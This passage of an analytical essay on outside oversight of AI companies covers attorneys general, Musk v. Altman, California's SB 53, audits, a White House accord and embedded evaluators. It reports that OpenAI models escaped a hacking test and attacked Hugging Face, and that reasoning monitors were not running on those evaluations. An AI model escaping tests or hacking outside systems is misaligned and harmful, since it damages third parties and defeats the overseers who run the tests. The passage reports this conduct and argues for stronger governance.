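If OpenAI broke the commitments it made to California and Delaware when it restructured, either attorney general could presumably sue. According to JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of any major change in its governance. She can object before the change happens, which is much easier than reversing it. The notice could matter most if OpenAI lists its shares. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over the company's board, and the Safety and Security Committee's rights, would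 survive a listing.

Some of these commitments are easier to enforce than others. Anyone can count the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano joined them about a month before the deadline. It is much harder to prove that directors kept their promise to ignore shareholders' interests when they decided a safety question.

California has also used laws that apply to any business. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence at the end of September 2026, and he sued on 16 November, eighteen weeks after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance by endangering the public, and of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found.

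*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the lawsuit seeks better monitoring, secure testing and $2,500 per violation. If each of the roughly 80 incidents Bonta cites counted as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000. If each of the 17,000 actions the models took in the attack counted separately, it would be $42.5 million. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in the spring, so even the larger penalty would hardly affect it. A court order on testing would matter more, because managers who disobeyed it could be held in contempt.

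Bonta's investigators may already know more than some of OpenAI's directors did, because the company told the investigators about incidents it had not made public. But the attorney general had to wait for an accident, whereas the committee could have asked in May whether any model had escaped from a test.

Attorneys general have their own weaknesses. An elected attorney general gains attention by suing a famous company, and may hesitate to offend a large employer. Attorneys general also seem to doubt that their existing powers are enough. Bonta and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general wrote to Congress to ask for immediate regulation of large AI developers, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

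### A court that could have removed Altman

*Musk v. Altman* is the closest an outside body has come to deciding whether Altman should keep his job. When Musk said he would seek Altman's removal, OpenAI objected in April that the trial was only weeks away (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). Musk also wanted the judge to remove Greg Brockman, undo OpenAI's restructuring, and make the defendants return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

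On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of discussion, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. To meet the legal time limit, his first claim had to concern harm from August 2021 or later, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), and the jurors decided that the harm was older. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

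MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only two of the eight questions on their form. Because they found that the claims were brought too late, they did not have to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Nobody ruled on whether Altman was honest or fit to lead the company.

The remaining claims mostly concern competition between AI companies rather than Altman's conduct. The judge has expressed doubts about them and appointed a mediator to help the two sides settle the whole dispute. Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost so that he could appeal without waiting for the others, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the litigation up to 10 August 2026. By then the judge had not granted his request and he had not filed an appeal. According to DW, she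 suggested that an appeal would be difficult because appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact.

The court imposed nothing on Altman, but the trial made public far more about his dismissal than the summary of the WilmerHale review had. Altman has "hardly emerged unscathed", as AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) puts it, but he kept his job and his seats on both boards.

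The evidence also came out two and a half years after the dismissal, and only because Altman had a very rich opponent. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, which gave him grounds to sue, and he owned a competitor that stood to gain if he won. A court can't act until someone sues, so a chief executive who avoids making such enemies may never face a lawsuit.

### Disclosure and audit laws

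Outsiders could rely less on lawsuits if developers had to publish more. Ellen Aprill, the nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because companies don't have to make much public.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) changes this a little. As enacted in 2025, its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish and follow a safety plan, and send the state summaries of how they have assessed catastrophic risks from models used inside the company. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if somebody's life is in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

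The definition of an incident leaves a large gap. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it on that ground only if somebody is killed or injured, and nobody was at Hugging Face. A second ground covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's models escaped during a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report the escape. A director who asked whether the company had reported everything the law requires might get a truthful yes without hearing about the escape.

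SB 53 neither allows the state to stop a release nor requires an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

Audits can check whether a company does what its published plan promises, but their value depends heavily on who hires the auditor. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and another $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that were badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by making a listed company's audit committee, rather than its managers, responsible for hiring and overseeing the auditor. A safety auditor who reported to directors in the same way would give them information from someone who did not work for the chief executive, while one hired and briefed by management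 would mostly repeat management's account.

An annual audit would also be too slow for some dangers. OpenAI's first known warning came less than seven weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so an annual auditor would probably have learned of the models' earlier escapes only after the attack.

State laws also face federal opposition. President Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety legislation, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

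### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

Trump prefers voluntary promises, and on 29 September 2026 he and leaders of six companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei, Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, signed for their companies, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. They promised "robust internal controls", an outside auditor and a board committee.

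Five of those six people are the chief executives whom the auditor and the committee would have to restrain. The committee would add little at OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have safety committees. SpaceX could set one up, but Musk could replace its members at will. The accord therefore requires the most from the boards least able to stand up to their chief executives, and no court can enforce it.

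A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. If a listed company tells investors that an outside auditor checks its safety controls, and no auditor does, the SEC or the investors can sue over the false statement. A chief executive can avoid that risk by describing the controls vaguely.

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by agreeing to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could see more than any regulator does now. For example, OpenAI has software that monitors what its models write while they reason, but Not For Private Gain notes that the company has admitted these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An evaluator working inside OpenAI could have discovered that by asking the engineers who ran the tests.

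However, the companies choose the evaluators and can stop working with them. An evaluator that wants to keep its access, and to gain the same access at other companies, has a reason to soften its criticism. Evaluators also can't halt a release, so they need others to act on their findings. They would be most useful if they could report directly to the directors without the chief executive's permission. By contrast, OpenAI restricted Apollo Research's conversations with employees.

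### Councils that could only advise

Technology companies have also created outside councils to advise them on ethics. In March 2019 Google announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as facial recognition. The members could give advice, but they could not block a product, require Google to give them the information they asked for, or make it explain why it had ignored their advice.

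More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, who led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google abolished it, saying that it could not work as intended in the current environment.

The council ended because of a dispute over its membership, before it had met or disagreed with Google about anything, so it is weak evidence about whether good advisers can influence a company. But Google could abolish it with a blog post, which no chief executive can do to a board. Employees had no formal power over the council either, but they had more influence than its members did.

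Advisers have most influence when they resign. Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, had an AI ethics board that voted eight to four in 2022 against a trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company was developing such drones for schools. Nine of the twelve board members decided to resign, and within days Axon paused the project. Their decision had an effect, but it left the company without most of its ethics board.

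### The three tests compared

The table compares how different kinds of board and an outside regulator do on the three tests. The regulator's row covers attorneys general too.

| Body | Does it get the information? | Does it judge independently? | Does its sanction hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listed company's board | Good on profits, which auditors check; on safety it relies mainly on managers | Formally yes, but less reliably as the chief executive's successes and allies accumulate | Usually, though directors seldom use it |
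| AI board that a nonprofit or trust appoints (OpenAI, Anthropic) | It can demand almost anything, but its members are part-time | Investors can't easily replace it; OpenAI's directors have business ties, and nobody has seen Anthropic's trustees oppose the founders | It is legally valid, but staff and partners may force a reversal, as in 2023 |
| Founder-controlled board (Meta, SpaceX) | It can ask the same questions, but has less reason to press for answers | Weak, because the founder elects the directors | No. Zuckerberg can replace the directors, and Musk must consent to his own dismissal |
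| Outside regulator | It can compel evidence, usually after something has gone wrong | Stronger, because voters or politicians choose it, though politics can influence it | Fines and court orders can hold, but seldom reach the chief executive's job |

An outside regulator adds most at founder-controlled companies. Musk's votes at SpaceX do not help him against a court order.

A regulator is also less vulnerable than a board to the kind of staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023. A threat by the staff to move to Microsoft would put less pressure on California, because the state's safety law also applies to Microsoft if it trains large enough models.

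A rule that covers every developer also lowers the cost of a delay for each one, which a board can't do because it controls only its own company. Suppose a three-month delay would cost a company $5 billion if its competitors went ahead, because customers would leave, but only $1 billion if everybody had to wait. A director who thinks the extra testing is worth $2 billion to the company and the public should vote against the delay in the first case and for it in the second.

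But a board can act on suspicion alone, which a regulator usually can't do. The directors of the pump company dismissed their founder over test results that broke no rule, because they no longer trusted her. An attorney general would have needed evidence of a violation, and perhaps of injury to a patient.

### Do outside checks make directors bolder or lazier?

Directors might use a regulator's findings to challenge a chief executive, or they might decide that safety is now the regulator's job.

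Before the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the plane, so Boeing's directors had apparent reason to think that somebody had checked it. But the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing later admitted, in an agreement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had misled the agency about the software involved in both crashes. The regulator and the board were therefore relying on the same company for their information, and each could have been reassured because the other seemed satisfied.

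After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane. In October 2019 Boeing's board removed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, as chairman. In December the head of the FAA told him that Boeing's timetable for returning the plane to service was unrealistic, and the board forced him out eleven days later. When Boeing announced his departure, it cited the need to repair its relationship with regulators. The directors might have acted anyway because Boeing was losing a great deal of money, but much of that loss came from the grounding. Although the FAA had no power to dismiss Muilenburg, it helped bring about his removal by making it more costly for Boeing to keep him.

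OpenAI's case gives more support to the hopeful view that outside checks strengthen boards. The attorneys general's terms added to its directors' duties, including deciding whether to halt a release, whereas Boeing's directors could treat the FAA's certificate as a reason to do less. An outside check can also make it easier for a nervous director to confront the chief executive, because she can say that the state will ask about a failed test instead of telling him that she doesn't believe him.

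Outside scrutiny is more likely to strengthen directors if the findings reach them directly and they have to respond. Suppose an auditor finds that nobody monitored a set of hacking tests. If the auditor tells only the chief executive, the directors may never find out. If the auditor tells only the state, the directors can leave the matter to the state. But if the auditor writes to both the state and the directors, and the directors have thirty days to explain what they have done, they can't plead ignorance or assume that someone else is handling the problem.
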